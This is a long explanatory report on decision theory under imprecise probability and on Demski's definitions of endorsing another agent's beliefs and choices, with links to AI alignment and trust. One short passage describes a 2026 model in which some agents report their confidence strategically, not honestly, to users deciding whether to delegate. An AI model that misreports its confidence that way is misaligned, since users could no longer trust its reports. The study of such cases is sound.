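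Let H be a claim with a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose you care only about money, and you know that Elga will offer you bet A and then immediately bet B, and that your opinion about H won't change in between.

| Bets accepted | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value if P(H) = 0.1 | Expected value if P(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
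| both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with an exact probability accepts bet A if that probability is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one of them. An agent that applies maximin expected utility to each bet separately refuses both, because their lowest expected values are −$5 and −$7.50. It gets nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed it $5.

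Elga considers several ways to avoid this result and rejects them all:

- The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45. It would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague to determine an exact probability, it seems too vague to determine an exact price.
- Refusing A could narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then accepts B. But by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident that it will rain.
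- On refusing A, the agent could plan to accept B. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If she faces B after refusing A, her options have exactly the same consequences as if nobody had ever offered her A. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in the first case if it lets her refuse B in the second.

The last objection relies on the same idea as Gustafsson's separability, that only what the agent can still get should matter.

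Elga later conceded that his argument doesn't work against maximin. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with showing why. A maximin agent that looks ahead sees that if it accepts A, it will also accept B, because adding B turns a worst case of −$5 into a certain $5. If it refuses A, it will refuse B as well and get nothing, so it accepts both. Comparing whole policies at the start gives the same answer, since the worst cases in the table are −$5 for A alone, −$7.50 for B alone, $5 for both and 0 for neither.

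But the agent has to know in advance that B will be offered. Otherwise it refuses A and then refuses B. The value of a bet also depends on which other bets the agent holds. On its own, B has a worst case of −$7.50, but it adds $10 to the guaranteed amount of an agent that already holds A. For an agent with an exact probability and utility linear in money, B is worth the same whether or not it holds A.

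### What looking ahead costs

Elga notes that maximin agents sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, an agent that conditionalizes every distribution switches its bet from "black or yellow" to red if it learns that the ball isn't yellow. This switch lowers its guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. If the bet pays $100, an agent that foresees the switch would pay up to $33 to avoid finding out whether the ball is yellow.

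Gustafsson uses the same urn in a money pump that forces a loss. You hold a ticket that pays $100 if the ball drawn is a winning colour, and a fair coin toss determines which colours win. After the toss, the dealer offers to change the winning colours for $2.

| Coin | Your ticket wins on | Lowest chance | For $2, it wins on | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | red or yellow | 1/3 | black or yellow | 2/3 |
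| tails | black | 0 | red | 1/3 |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, a maximin agent that considers only the urn then accepts the offer. But before the toss, the original ticket has exactly a 1/2 chance of winning, because each colour wins on one side of the coin. After both changes, the chance is still 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. The agent would therefore pay $2 without improving its chance of winning. If it foresees this, it will pay $1 in advance to stop the dealer from making the offer, although it could have kept its ticket for free by refusing.

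An agent that compares whole policies before the toss avoids the loss by planning to refuse both changes. This guarantees an expected $50, compared with $48 for accepting both and about $32 for accepting only one, which leaves the colours unbalanced.

To carry out that plan after heads, the agent has to consider what would have made its ticket win if the coin had landed tails. The infra-Bayesian update makes this possible by recording utility from events that didn't happen. Someone who had the same information about the urn but received the ticket only after the toss would accept the change. So an infra-Bayesian avoids the pump, but only by violating separability.

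### Bewley's unanimity rule

Maximin can compare every pair of options because it reduces each option to a single number. The economist Truman Bewley also uses a set of distributions, but he drops the completeness axiom in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002). His agent finds one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. If each option has the higher expected utility under some distribution, the agent has a preference gap between them.

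In Elga's example, the agent has a preference gap between bet A and not betting, and another between bet B and not betting. But it prefers accepting both bets to accepting neither, because together they pay $5 whether or not H is true.

The rule often gives no verdict, so Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent keeps the status quo unless someone offers it something it prefers. An agent that applies inertia to one offer at a time avoids Chang's pump, because it never swaps the egg for the album. But it refuses A and then B, and so misses the $5. It would also refuse to swap the egg for the album even if the dealer's next offer were the egg plus a dollar.

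Thornley's policy solves this problem. If the agent has refused A, it has turned down a chance to get a guaranteed $5. Refusing B as well would leave it with nothing, which is worse than the $5, so it accepts B. This is the planning proposal that Elga rejected because of Sally. A defender can grant that her preferences leave B optional in both cases and still deny that she must use the same tiebreaker in both.

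In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) models an agent that has no preference when it isn't confident enough in the relevant beliefs for what is at stake. For example, someone might prefer to bet a dollar on rain but have no preference about whether to bet their savings.

Maximin can be seen as a cautious way of filling the gaps in Bewley's preferences, by ranking options according to their worst cases. If both agents use the same set of distributions, any option that Bewley's agent finds at least as good as another also has at least as good a worst case. However, maximin can turn a strict preference into indifference. Suppose a free ticket pays $1 if an event occurs, and the event's probability could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Bewley's agent prefers the ticket to nothing, but a maximin agent is indifferent, because the ticket's worst case is 0. *Subjective Complexity Under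 Uncertainty* (2020) points out that preserving all of Bewley's strict preferences would conflict with the continuity axiom.

Filling the gaps in this way also weakens the independence axiom. Bewley's agent satisfies the full axiom, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent satisfies it only when the option mixed in is constant across states.

| Framework | Completeness | Independence | Single probability | Conditionalization | Values on worlds |
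|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard expected utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Event-based utility (Jeffrey and Bolker) | yes | weaker averaging axiom | yes, but preferences may not determine it | allowed, but not an axiom | no |
| Radical probabilism | not specified | not specified | yes | optional | not specified |
| Demski's version of logical induction | yes | approximate, exact only in the limit | one price per sentence, coherent only in the limit | no | only in the limit |
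| Unanimity rule (Bewley) | no | yes | no | yes, for each distribution | yes |
| Infra-Bayesianism | yes | only when mixing in constant options | no | only if there is a single distribution | yes, on histories or computations |

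## What is it to endorse another's judgement or to see it as an agent?

The theories compared so far describe an agent by its preferences, including preferences between options it will never face. Demski finds this starting point unnatural, because offering an agent all those options would take it out of the environment it lives in. In December 2023 he instead asked what it is for one agent to think of something as another agent, an attitude the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. For simplicity, Demski's definitions use an ordinary utility function, even though he has argued against utility functions.

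### Predicting the destination but not the turns

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict which way he will go at each junction, but you are confident that you will arrive in time for your flight because you know what he wants and trust him to find a way.

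Yudkowsky's other example is Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would make the same guesses about either man's next move, but can still believe Kasparov is better, which amounts to predicting that he will win.

One reader objected that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, yet we know the ball will end up in the hole, and nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another replied that the chances of each bounce are enough to show that the ball reaches the bottom, but that to predict Kasparov's win you have to know he is trying to win. In principle, the chances of every move in every position would also predict the winner, but a weak player doesn't know them and can predict the win without them by knowing Kasparov's goal.

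### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turns this idea into a number. We rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and give each one the probability it would have if nothing were steering towards it. Let F be the total probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Its optimisation power, in bits, is then

log₂(1 / F)

Suppose the drive to the airport has ten junctions with three choices at each, which makes 59,049 possible routes. If 58 of them get you there at least as early as your friend's route, a driver who turned at random would do as well about once in 1,018 trips, so your friend has exerted about 10 bits of optimisation.

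The number of bits depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a driver who follows the road signs and arrives that early half the time, the same trip shows only 1 bit of optimisation. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) questions what counts as a random try. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution, which could describe what we expect if the agent does nothing or takes some default action.

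A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser, either. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance produces such a result only once in 1,024 tries.

Demski objects that the baseline is artificial. You can't use your actual beliefs about the drive, because you believe your friend will get you to the airport. You have to forget that he is a capable driver while keeping everything else you know about the city. To do that, you must already have identified him as the agent, so you can't use the measure to find agents.

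One critic replied that people do this easily when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski agrees, but doubts that this can be made mathematical in a satisfying way without relying on some other way of detecting agents.

### Endorsing a belief

Demski's alternative starts from the observer's honest beliefs. Let P₁ be Alice's probabilities and P₂ Bob's. Alice belief-endorses Bob about an event X if

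P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

In words, if Alice supposes that Bob gives X a probability of p, she gives X that probability too. Demski leaves it implicit that this must hold for every probability Bob might give X.

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and Bob looks at it but Alice doesn't. Bob misreads a coin once in a hundred times and allows for this, so his probability for heads is either 0.99 or 0.01. Alice gives a probability of 0.495 to the coin landing heads and Bob reading it correctly, and 0.005 to it landing tails and Bob misreading it as heads. Her probability for heads, given that Bob's is 0.99, is therefore 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99, so she endorses his belief.

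Bob doesn't endorse her judgement. Knowing that she is at 0.5 gives him no reason to move from 0.99. Demski considers this asymmetry essential, because if we could endorse only people who already agreed with us, we could never improve.

The definition requires Alice to accept Bob's exact probability, though she doesn't have to think him infallible. If Bob ignored his occasional misreadings and became certain, her own probability would be only 0.99. She would still learn a great deal from him. *Local Trust* describes a weaker relation that allows for this, in which you prefer someone's probabilities to your own for making decisions without adopting them exactly.

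If P₂ is Alice's own future belief, the condition is van Fraassen's reflection principle. Demski wants to study the relation wherever it holds, and doesn't claim that Alice must always satisfy the principle.

### What the quotation marks do

Alice can assign a probability to Bob's belief only if she has an event that corresponds to it. The quotation marks denote the translation of "Bob gives heads 0.99" into such an event. Demski compares this to how Kurt Gödel coded statements about arithmetic as numbers so that arithmetic could refer to them.

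Suppose Bob nods if he thinks a coin landed heads and shakes his head if he thinks it landed tails, and that Alice assigns heads a probability of 0.99 when she sees him nod. If she translates a nod as "0.99 for heads", she endorses the belief she attributes to him. If she mistakenly translates it as "0.01 for heads", she doesn't, because her own probability for heads after a nod is still 0.99.

However, anything can count as a belief unless something restricts the translation. If dark clouds raise Alice's probability of rain to 0.8, she can translate "the clouds are dark" as "the sky gives rain a probability of 0.8", and the condition holds even though the clouds are only a sign of rain.

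### From beliefs to choices

Expectation endorsement extends the definition from events to any random variable V, such as tomorrow's temperature:

E₁(V | "E₂(V) = x") = x

Here E₁ and E₂ are Alice's and Bob's expected values. Belief endorsement is the special case where V is 1 if X is true and 0 otherwise.

But averages don't work for choices. If Bob has to pick one of three doors, an expected value of 2 could mean that he favours door 2 or that he has no idea. Demski therefore introduces a choice function. Let C₁(U) be the option Alice would pick from a set A if she were pursuing the goal U with her present beliefs, and let C₂(U) be Bob's pick. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing U if

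C₁(U | "C₂(U) = a") = a

In other words, if Alice had Bob's goal and knew that he had picked a, she would pick a too. There are two versions, depending on the kind of goal.

In selection endorsement, the value of an option depends only on the option itself. For example, a round trip through twenty towns with known distances between them can take about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, each with a fixed length. If Alice wants the shortest route and has limited computing power, she may well adopt Bob's answer, whereas with unlimited computing power she would already know the shortest route and would learn nothing from him. Demski first assumed that Alice always picks the option with the highest expected utility, but dropped this assumption because it gave her unlimited computing power. A choice function can instead describe a limited search.

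Control endorsement is Demski's account of seeing something as an agent. In this account, the value of an option also depends on the rest of the world, so the goal is a function U(ω, a) of a world ω and an option a. If Alice chooses by expected utility, the condition is that a maximises the expected value of U(ω, a) given that Bob chose a.

Alice is now the passenger, and Bob is driving. They reach a junction where only one of three roads will get them to the airport in time, and she gives each road a 1/3 probability of being the right one. She thinks Bob takes the right road 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. If he turns left, her probability for the left road rises to 0.95, and the other two fall to 0.025 each. If she wanted to reach the airport, she would then turn left as well. The same holds whichever road he takes, so she control-endorses him as trying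 to reach the airport, without having to forget anything about him.

Alice doesn't need to share Bob's goal, and might be hoping to miss the flight. If she does share it, Demski calls the relation absolute endorsement. He speculates that if Alice absolutely endorsed Bob's actions, she should be content to let him modify her source code. That would require her to endorse his choices about her code as well as his choices of road, since she could trust him to choose a road but not to change her code.

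### Accuracy as a goal

Control endorsement covers all the earlier forms. A goal may ignore the rest of the world, which gives selection endorsement, or it may be to report a number as accurately as possible. Suppose Alice must report a probability r for X and loses the squared difference between r and the truth, which is 1 or 0. If her actual probability is q, her expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

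which is lowest when r = q. She would therefore copy Bob's number p exactly when her own probability, given his, is p. This is belief endorsement again. The same scoring rule applied to a random variable gives expectation endorsement, because an expected value is the report with the smallest expected squared error.

Demski uses this connection to explain meaning. On his view, a symbol refers to something if some process has optimised the symbol to correspond accurately to that thing. Dark clouds carry information about rain but don't refer to it, because no process has optimised them to be accurate. People do optimise words, for instance by writing dictionaries and correcting someone who confuses "imply" with "infer".

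On Demski's account, a liar who claims to be very wealthy gives his words no meaning himself, because he chose them for their effect on his audience and not for their accuracy. The words get their meaning from the wider community of speakers, which discourages lying. Demski accepts that this departs from ordinary usage, in which we would say the liar means that he is very wealthy.

### Ranking judges

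Control endorsement is all or nothing, whereas optimisation power comes in degrees. In the example of the three roads, Alice would copy Bob even if he were right only 40% of the time, because the road he chose would still be more likely to be the right one than either of the others.

To recover some of this information, Demski compares judges with each other. Alice endorses Carol given Bob if, when she knows both their choices, she would still copy Carol's:

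C₁(U | "Bob chooses b" and "Carol chooses c") = c

If Alice endorses Bob's and Carol's judgements separately, endorses Carol's given Bob's, and doesn't endorse Bob's given Carol's, she trusts Carol more than Bob. Demski expected this relation to be transitive, which would put judges in a partial order, but he hadn't checked.

A commenter found a counterexample. Someone tosses a fair coin out of Alice's sight, and she wants to match it by playing 1 for heads or 0 for tails. There are three judges:

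- Y sees the coin and plays the matching number, but errs one time in four.
- Z does the same, but errs only one time in a hundred, independently of Y.
- X plays 1 if Z has erred and 0 otherwise.

| Alice knows the choices of | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | copies Y, since X's choice says nothing about the coin | endorses Y given X |
| Y and Z | copies Z | endorses Z given Y |
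| X and Z | copies Z if X plays 0, and does the opposite of Z if X plays 1 | doesn't endorse Z given X |

In the second row, if Y and Z disagree, exactly one of them has erred. The odds that it was Y are (1/4 × 99/100) to (3/4 × 1/100), or 33 to 1. The relation isn't transitive. If it were, the first two rows would imply that Alice endorses Z given X, but she doesn't, because one time in a hundred she learns from X's choice that Z is wrong. She doesn't endorse X given Z either, so X and Z are unranked.

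The commenter gave a similar example for beliefs. Y and Z now each err one time in four, and Y reports a probability of 0.75 or 0.25 for heads. A fourth judge, W, combines their readings and reports 0.9 if both are heads, 0.1 if both are tails and 0.5 if they differ. (The commenter had 15/16 and 1/16 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, but two independent readings that agree are right nine times out of ten.) Alice endorses Y given X and W given Y. But if W reports 0.9 and X signals that Z has erred, then Y has erred too, and the coin certainly landed tails.

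Both examples work because X carries information about another judge's errors. In the coin game, if every judge errs less than half the time and independently of the others, Alice can rank them by their error rates, and this ranking is transitive. The commenter thought that requiring independence in general was probably too strong. Real experts often know something about one another's mistakes. Demski hasn't proposed a requirement to replace independence.

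### Are children agents?

Demski's informal summary, that we see agency when something is better than us at doing something, seems to leave out young children. They are clearly agents, even though adults do nearly everything better. Similarly, a strong chess player wouldn't copy a beginner's moves, even if someone weaker would.

The formal definition has the same difficulty. Suppose there are only two roads, Bob chooses correctly 80% of the time, and Alice already gives a probability of 0.9 to the left road being correct. If Bob goes right, her odds still favour left by 9 to 4 (0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8). She wouldn't copy him, so she doesn't endorse him. She would have endorsed him if she had started at 0.5.

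Demski replies that children pursuing their own goals surprise us often enough to count as agents by his definition. When they don't, we can judge them using the beliefs of someone with less data, memory or time to think. He also suggests that Alice should judge from her prior instead of her current beliefs. Another commenter observes that the answer depends on how finely we divide up the actions. A child may be clumsy at picking up a toy, but an adult would do much worse if she had to choose the angle of each of the child's joints.

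Moving to a more limited perspective makes the definition very broad, though. Someone who doesn't know which way the ground slopes would follow a rolling ball if she wanted to reach the bottom of the valley. She therefore control-endorses the ball, so the pinball is an agent by this standard after all.

Yudkowsky has two further conditions that would exclude the ball. The first is that describing a mind's goals and powers must save more words than the description uses. If thirty coin tosses land in a random-looking order, we could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, but stating the goal takes as long as listing the tosses. The second is that there must be no better description that doesn't mention goals. The ball fails this condition because "it rolls downhill" is enough. Demski suggests that an interpretation is better if it uses a simpler utility function, but this wouldn't exclude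 the ball, since "reach the lowest point" is very simple.

### When the observer can predict every step

Under Yudkowsky's conditions, even people might not count as agents to a powerful enough observer, because it could predict a brain as we predict the moving parts of a machine. Demski had earlier called the kind of agency that disappears when we look too closely "Vingean agency", after Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

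One critic didn't see why this was a problem. We can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing the densities of helium and air. Someone who could track every molecule wouldn't need the concept of density, but that doesn't make it less useful to us. Demski is mainly concerned about theories that leave out limited observers, as representation theorems do by assuming that we know all of an agent's choices. He compares this omission to studying heat without any notion of uncertainty.

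Control endorsement, as defined, is compatible with perfect prediction. If Alice knows that a thermostat is about to turn on the heating, and she would turn it on herself, she would still copy the thermostat's choice. She has no reason to consult the thermostat, because she would learn nothing new from it. The definition therefore requires only that Alice can't see a better option, which is a weaker condition than Demski's informal summary suggests.

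### Agency without an observer

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states (its basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. Whether a system meets this definition doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

Flint's simplest example of an optimising system is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at about 1.414. A building site, including its workers, is also an optimising system, because if someone knocks down a wall, the workers rebuild it. A satellite isn't one, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

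On this definition a ball in a valley is an optimising system, but a weak one. A barrier would stop it, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. We could also give the robot a new target by changing a few bits of its memory, while no tiny change would send the ball somewhere else. The definition also doesn't require us to say which part of a system is the agent. A tree grows towards its full height even if someone cuts off some branches, but it can't be divided into an optimiser and a thing being optimised.

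Demski acknowledges that Flint's definition avoids Yudkowsky's baseline, but he sees other drawbacks. The definition suits lasting goals, such as being president, better than goals with a date, such as becoming president in 2030. It also relies on disturbances that may never happen. Someone still has to decide how large the basin and the target set must be, and another critic complained that Flint gives no rule for this.

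Demski expects his definition to be more useful for AI alignment because it is closer to the question of whether we trust an optimiser, though he admits that he has no well-developed argument for this. The critic who had defended Yudkowsky's baseline thought that Demski and Flint were describing different things. Without knowing much chemistry, we can predict that erosion will wear down mountains, but erosion has no beliefs that anyone could endorse. The critic seems right, since Flint's definition identifies processes that reliably reach some state, while Demski's identifies those whose choices an observer would adopt.

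### Endorsement and legitimacy

People sometimes endorse judgements that they shouldn't. Demski therefore distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, and compares this to the distinction between utility and goodness. Utility represents whatever an agent prefers, while "good" refers to what we actually care about. Similarly, an agent can endorse any process of reasoning, but a process is legitimate only if it reliably tends towards the truth. Correct proofs and well-conducted science are legitimate, but a pill that makes you want to commit murder isn't, and neither is wireheading (tampering with your own reward signal).

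Demski takes the term from Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, whose premises are that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are problematic, and that AI systems can increasingly influence them. Ammann borrowed the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Whether someone came to love jazz legitimately depends on how it happened, not on whether loving jazz is good. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems should also not prevent legitimate changes.

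Consent isn't a perfect test of legitimacy, because a child who feels forced to do mathematics homework may come to love mathematics as a result and be grateful later. Gratitude isn't a perfect test either, since someone who had taken the murder pill might be glad of it. Demski thinks some changes may be legitimate even though we would never agree to them in advance, but he can't say precisely what would make them legitimate.

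Demski suspects that we would prefer to align AI systems to legitimacy, but can align them only to particular forms of endorsement and hope that these are close enough. A system aligned to endorsement could do more or less only what people would consent to, which might rule out some legitimate changes. He still objects to building a superintelligent system that overrides people's endorsement in such cases, because its builders would be imposing on everyone else their own guess about which values are legitimate.

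## Do those definitions survive without a utility function or a single prior?

Demski thinks his definitions of endorsement already work for a radical probabilist. He also expects them to extend to values without utility functions, and he doubts that infra-Bayesian versions would be hard to define. But he doesn't write any of these versions down. The event-based and infra-Bayesian definitions below, and the worked examples for all three frameworks, are this report's extrapolations from his definitions.

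### Recent work on trust

Work on trust from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the standard assumptions. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when Alice should let Bob decide for her. They assume both maximise expected utility with exact probabilities and leave other kinds of agent to future work.

They start from a theorem that Dorst and colleagues published in 2021. If Alice and Bob have the same values, she should be willing to hand him any decision whatever if and only if she totally trusts him. This means that for every random variable X and every number t,

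E₁(X | E₂(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

So if Alice learns that Bob expects X to be at least t, she expects that too. Total trust is weaker than expectation endorsement, because Alice doesn't have to adopt Bob's exact number. For example, say Alice gives each of two possibilities, a and b, a probability of 0.5. If a is true, Bob's probability for a is 0.8, and if b is true, his probability for b is 0.9. Alice totally trusts Bob but doesn't endorse his expectations, because if she learned that his probability for a is 0.8, she would infer that a is true and give it probability 1.

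The requirement for handing Bob every decision is much stricter if his values may differ from Alice's. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that he would have to share every strict preference Alice had between two acts once she learned his beliefs and utilities. But handing over one kind of decision can make sense even if Bob's values are quite different, as when people use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

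Alice may also have to rely on what Bob tells her about his beliefs. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides whether to delegate a task after an agent reports its confidence. Some agents report honestly and others strategically. She will delegate regardless of the report only if she thinks the agent is capable and isn't too sure that it is honest. If she were nearly certain of its honesty, a report of low confidence would be a reliable sign of a hard task, and she would keep the task herself.

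Demski has continued to work on these questions. *Understanding Trust project update* describes a project he ran in 2025, and two of its participants became co-authors of his paper *Understanding Trust*. In *Abram Demski*, his profile for the AI safety research programme MATS, he writes that there are still fundamental unknowns about how one agent can trust another.

### Replacing expected utility with desirability

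Suppose Alice values events, as in Jeffrey's theory. Bob names a road, and Alice is at the wheel. A natural definition is that she endorses his choice of road a if, for every other road a′,

V(Alice takes a and Bob names a) ≥ V(Alice takes a′ and Bob names a)

In the earlier example with three roads, Bob names the right one 95% of the time. If arriving in time is worth 10 and missing the flight is worth 0, taking the road he names has a desirability of 9.5, compared with 0.25 for either of the others. She endorses his choice, as before.

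However, this version doesn't apply if Bob is driving, because "Bob turns left and the car goes right" is impossible, and Jeffrey's agent doesn't rank impossible events. Alice can therefore endorse only choices that she could override. Demski's definition avoids this restriction because U(ω, a) assigns a value to turning right even in a world where Bob turns left.

The two definitions can also disagree if Alice's own action is evidence about something she can't affect. Suppose she faces Lewis's prisoner's dilemma with her twin, and Bob advises her to act nasty. She learns nothing from his advice about what the twin will do.

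| Definition | Value of acting nice | Value of acting nasty | Does Alice endorse Bob's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| utility function, if the twin acts nice | 5 | 7 | yes |
| utility function, if the twin acts nasty | 0 | 1 | yes |
| desirability | 4.5 | 1.6 | no |

Philosophers who think a self-interested person should act nasty will conclude that the event-based version gives the wrong answer here. They could repair it by holding fixed whatever Alice's action can't affect, but they would then need to add a causal theory to Jeffrey's decision theory.

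### Attributing a goal to Bob

So far Alice has used her own desirabilities, which gives only what Demski calls absolute endorsement. If she hopes to miss the flight, she needs some other way to represent Bob as trying to catch it.

She can do this with a second desirability function, W. She sets W at 10 for arriving in time and 0 for missing the flight, and uses her own probabilities to average these values for other events. Taking the road Bob names has a W of 9.5, as before, so she can endorse him as pursuing W without assigning a number to any whole world.

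But she can no longer specify his goal independently of her beliefs. A utility function on worlds stays the same when she changes her mind about which worlds are likely, but W is an average that depends on her probabilities. This causes no trouble if she conditionalizes, because the value of an event after learning E is the old value of that event together with E. If she revises her beliefs in some other way, she has to decide which of the old averages still describe Bob's goal.

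Alice faces the same question when she thinks of a new possibility. Suppose she has seen Bob as trying to reach Mars, and then learns about a machine that destroys travellers and builds copies of them there. The value she attributed to arriving doesn't determine whether Bob would be content to arrive as a copy. A utility function covering both ways of arriving would settle this, but she couldn't have written one down before hearing of the machine.

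The event-based theory causes a different problem for belief endorsement. Alice's preferences may fit several probability functions, and she may endorse Bob's beliefs according to one of them but not another. For example, suppose the earlier description of an agent's attitudes to rain applies to Alice, so that rain has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −4, and no rain has a desirability of 8. Bob is a forecaster who gives rain a probability of either 0.6 or 0.1, and his forecast doesn't change how good or bad rain would be.

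| Bob's probability for rain | Alice's, given Bob's, in the first description | Alice's, given Bob's, in the second description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last column uses the alternative probabilities from the earlier table, which lower the probability of rain from 0.25 to 0.1375. Both descriptions rank every event the same way, so Alice endorses the same agents' choices under either one. But her preferences don't determine whether she endorses Bob's forecasts. Joyce's solution, which adds axioms about belief, would determine this.

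### Endorsement and deference

If Alice updates by conditionalizing, P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") is both her current probability for X on the supposition that Bob's is p, and the probability she would have after learning exactly that. A radical probabilist can change her beliefs in other ways, so the two can differ. We can keep "endorsement" for the present judgement and use "deference" for actually coming to share Bob's belief after learning it.

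Someone can defer without endorsing. Suppose Alice is about to meet a hypnotist who will convince her that a coin landed heads, although he hasn't seen how it landed. She expects to assign heads a probability of 0.99 afterwards, but her present probability for heads, given what he will say, is still 0.5.

Alice can also endorse without deferring. Suppose Bob is a careful mathematician, and Alice would give a conjecture probability 0.8 if she supposed that Bob did. If she heard his opinion, she would spend an afternoon checking his reasons. She thinks there is a 75% chance that she would end up at 0.95 and a 25% chance that she would end up at 0.35. The average is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8, as Demski's rule about free updates requires, but she would never end up at 0.8.

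Demski says informally that you endorse a process if you would adopt its conclusions once you learned them, which sounds like deference. His formula, however, expresses the present judgement, and his reasons favour that reading. He thinks it can be irrational to endorse beliefs you know you will have, such as those you will hold when drunk. He also wants Alice to judge Bob from her own perspective, preferably using her prior. If we defined endorsement by what she would come to believe, the hypnotist would pass the test whenever the hypnosis worked.

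Radical probabilism also helps with cases where Bob's advantage is computing power. Suppose Bob tries to say whether some distant digit of π is even. The answer is the same in every world, so an Alice who knew all logical truths would learn nothing from him. An Alice who uses logical induction can instead give "even" a probability of 0.5 now and 0.95 conditional on Bob saying "even". She can therefore endorse him as pursuing a logically uncertain goal.

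Endorsement depends on what Alice would do given each answer Bob might give. But if Bob is a program with a fixed answer, one of those answers is logically impossible for him, and a logical inductor's beliefs about impossible suppositions may be poor.

### When Alice knows Bob's reliability only as a range

An infra-Bayesian Alice may have no exact probability that Bob is right. Suppose there are two roads, each with a 0.5 chance of being the right one. Bob names the right road with probability r, whichever road it is, and Alice knows only a range for r. Taking the right road is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.

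| Alice's plan | Value for a given r | Worst case if r is 0.6 to 0.9 | Worst case if r is 0.4 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy Bob | r | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| do the opposite | 1 − r | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always go left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the range for Bob's reliability is 0.6 to 0.9, Alice copies him without adopting an exact probability for his road, so control endorsement survives. If the range is 0.4 to 0.9, she does better in the worst case by ignoring him. Always going left gives her the same guarantee as flipping an unpredictable coin, so she doesn't need the coin. A Bayesian who considered every reliability in that range equally likely would put Bob's at 0.65 and copy him.

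Exact belief endorsement doesn't apply here, but total trust partly does, because it requires only an inequality. Suppose Bob always gives 0.6 to the road he names. If his reliability r is between 0.6 and 0.9, he is either accurate about it or too modest. For every r in that range, letting him make a decision that depends only on which road is right is at least as good as any option Alice could pick without his help.

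The link between belief and accuracy also weakens. A Bayesian who wants to minimise her expected squared error reports her actual probability. An infra-Bayesian who wants to minimise the worst-case expected squared error reports the number in her range closest to 0.5. For Bob's road, she reports 0.6 if r is between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.5 if it is between 0.4 and 0.9. She may therefore report the same number as Bob even though her range is much wider than his.

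The infra-Bayesian update rule causes a more serious problem. In Demski's definition, Alice first supposes that Bob chose a, and then asks what she would do if she had the goal U. An infra-Bayesian can't separate these steps, because her update on Bob's choice depends on the utility she would have received if he had chosen something else.

Consider again the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Bob sees the ball that someone draws. If it is yellow he does nothing, and otherwise he bets on red. His bet therefore tells Alice only that the ball isn't yellow. She then has to choose between red and black:

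- If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, she chooses red and so endorses Bob's bet.
- If a yellow ball would have paid 1, she chooses black and doesn't endorse it.

Bob and the urn are the same in both cases. For control endorsement, the obvious solution is for Alice to also use the goal she attributes to Bob when she updates, since she already imagines having it. Belief endorsement doesn't mention a goal, so an infra-Bayesian version would have to add one or use a different update rule.

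### Kosoy's measure of agency

In Kosoy's account, a program is an agent to the degree that its policy outperforms random policies on some simple utility function. This definition still uses a utility function, but it doesn't depend on whether an observer would copy anyone.

The function has to be simple because any behaviour is optimal for a function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy therefore subtracts the complexity of the goal. Roughly, the score is

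−log₂(chance that a random policy does at least as well) − (bits needed to describe the utility function)

She also subtracts a penalty for attributing unusual beliefs to the agent. If the goal and beliefs are fixed, the measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power applied to policies instead of outcomes.

In the drive to the airport, a driver choosing turns at random would do as well as your friend about once in 1,018 trips, which is worth 10 bits. If describing the goal of arriving early takes 4 bits, the score is 6. We could instead say that your friend wanted to drive exactly that route. Only one of the 59,049 routes achieves this goal, which is worth 15.8 bits, but specifying the route takes about as many bits, so the score is close to 0.

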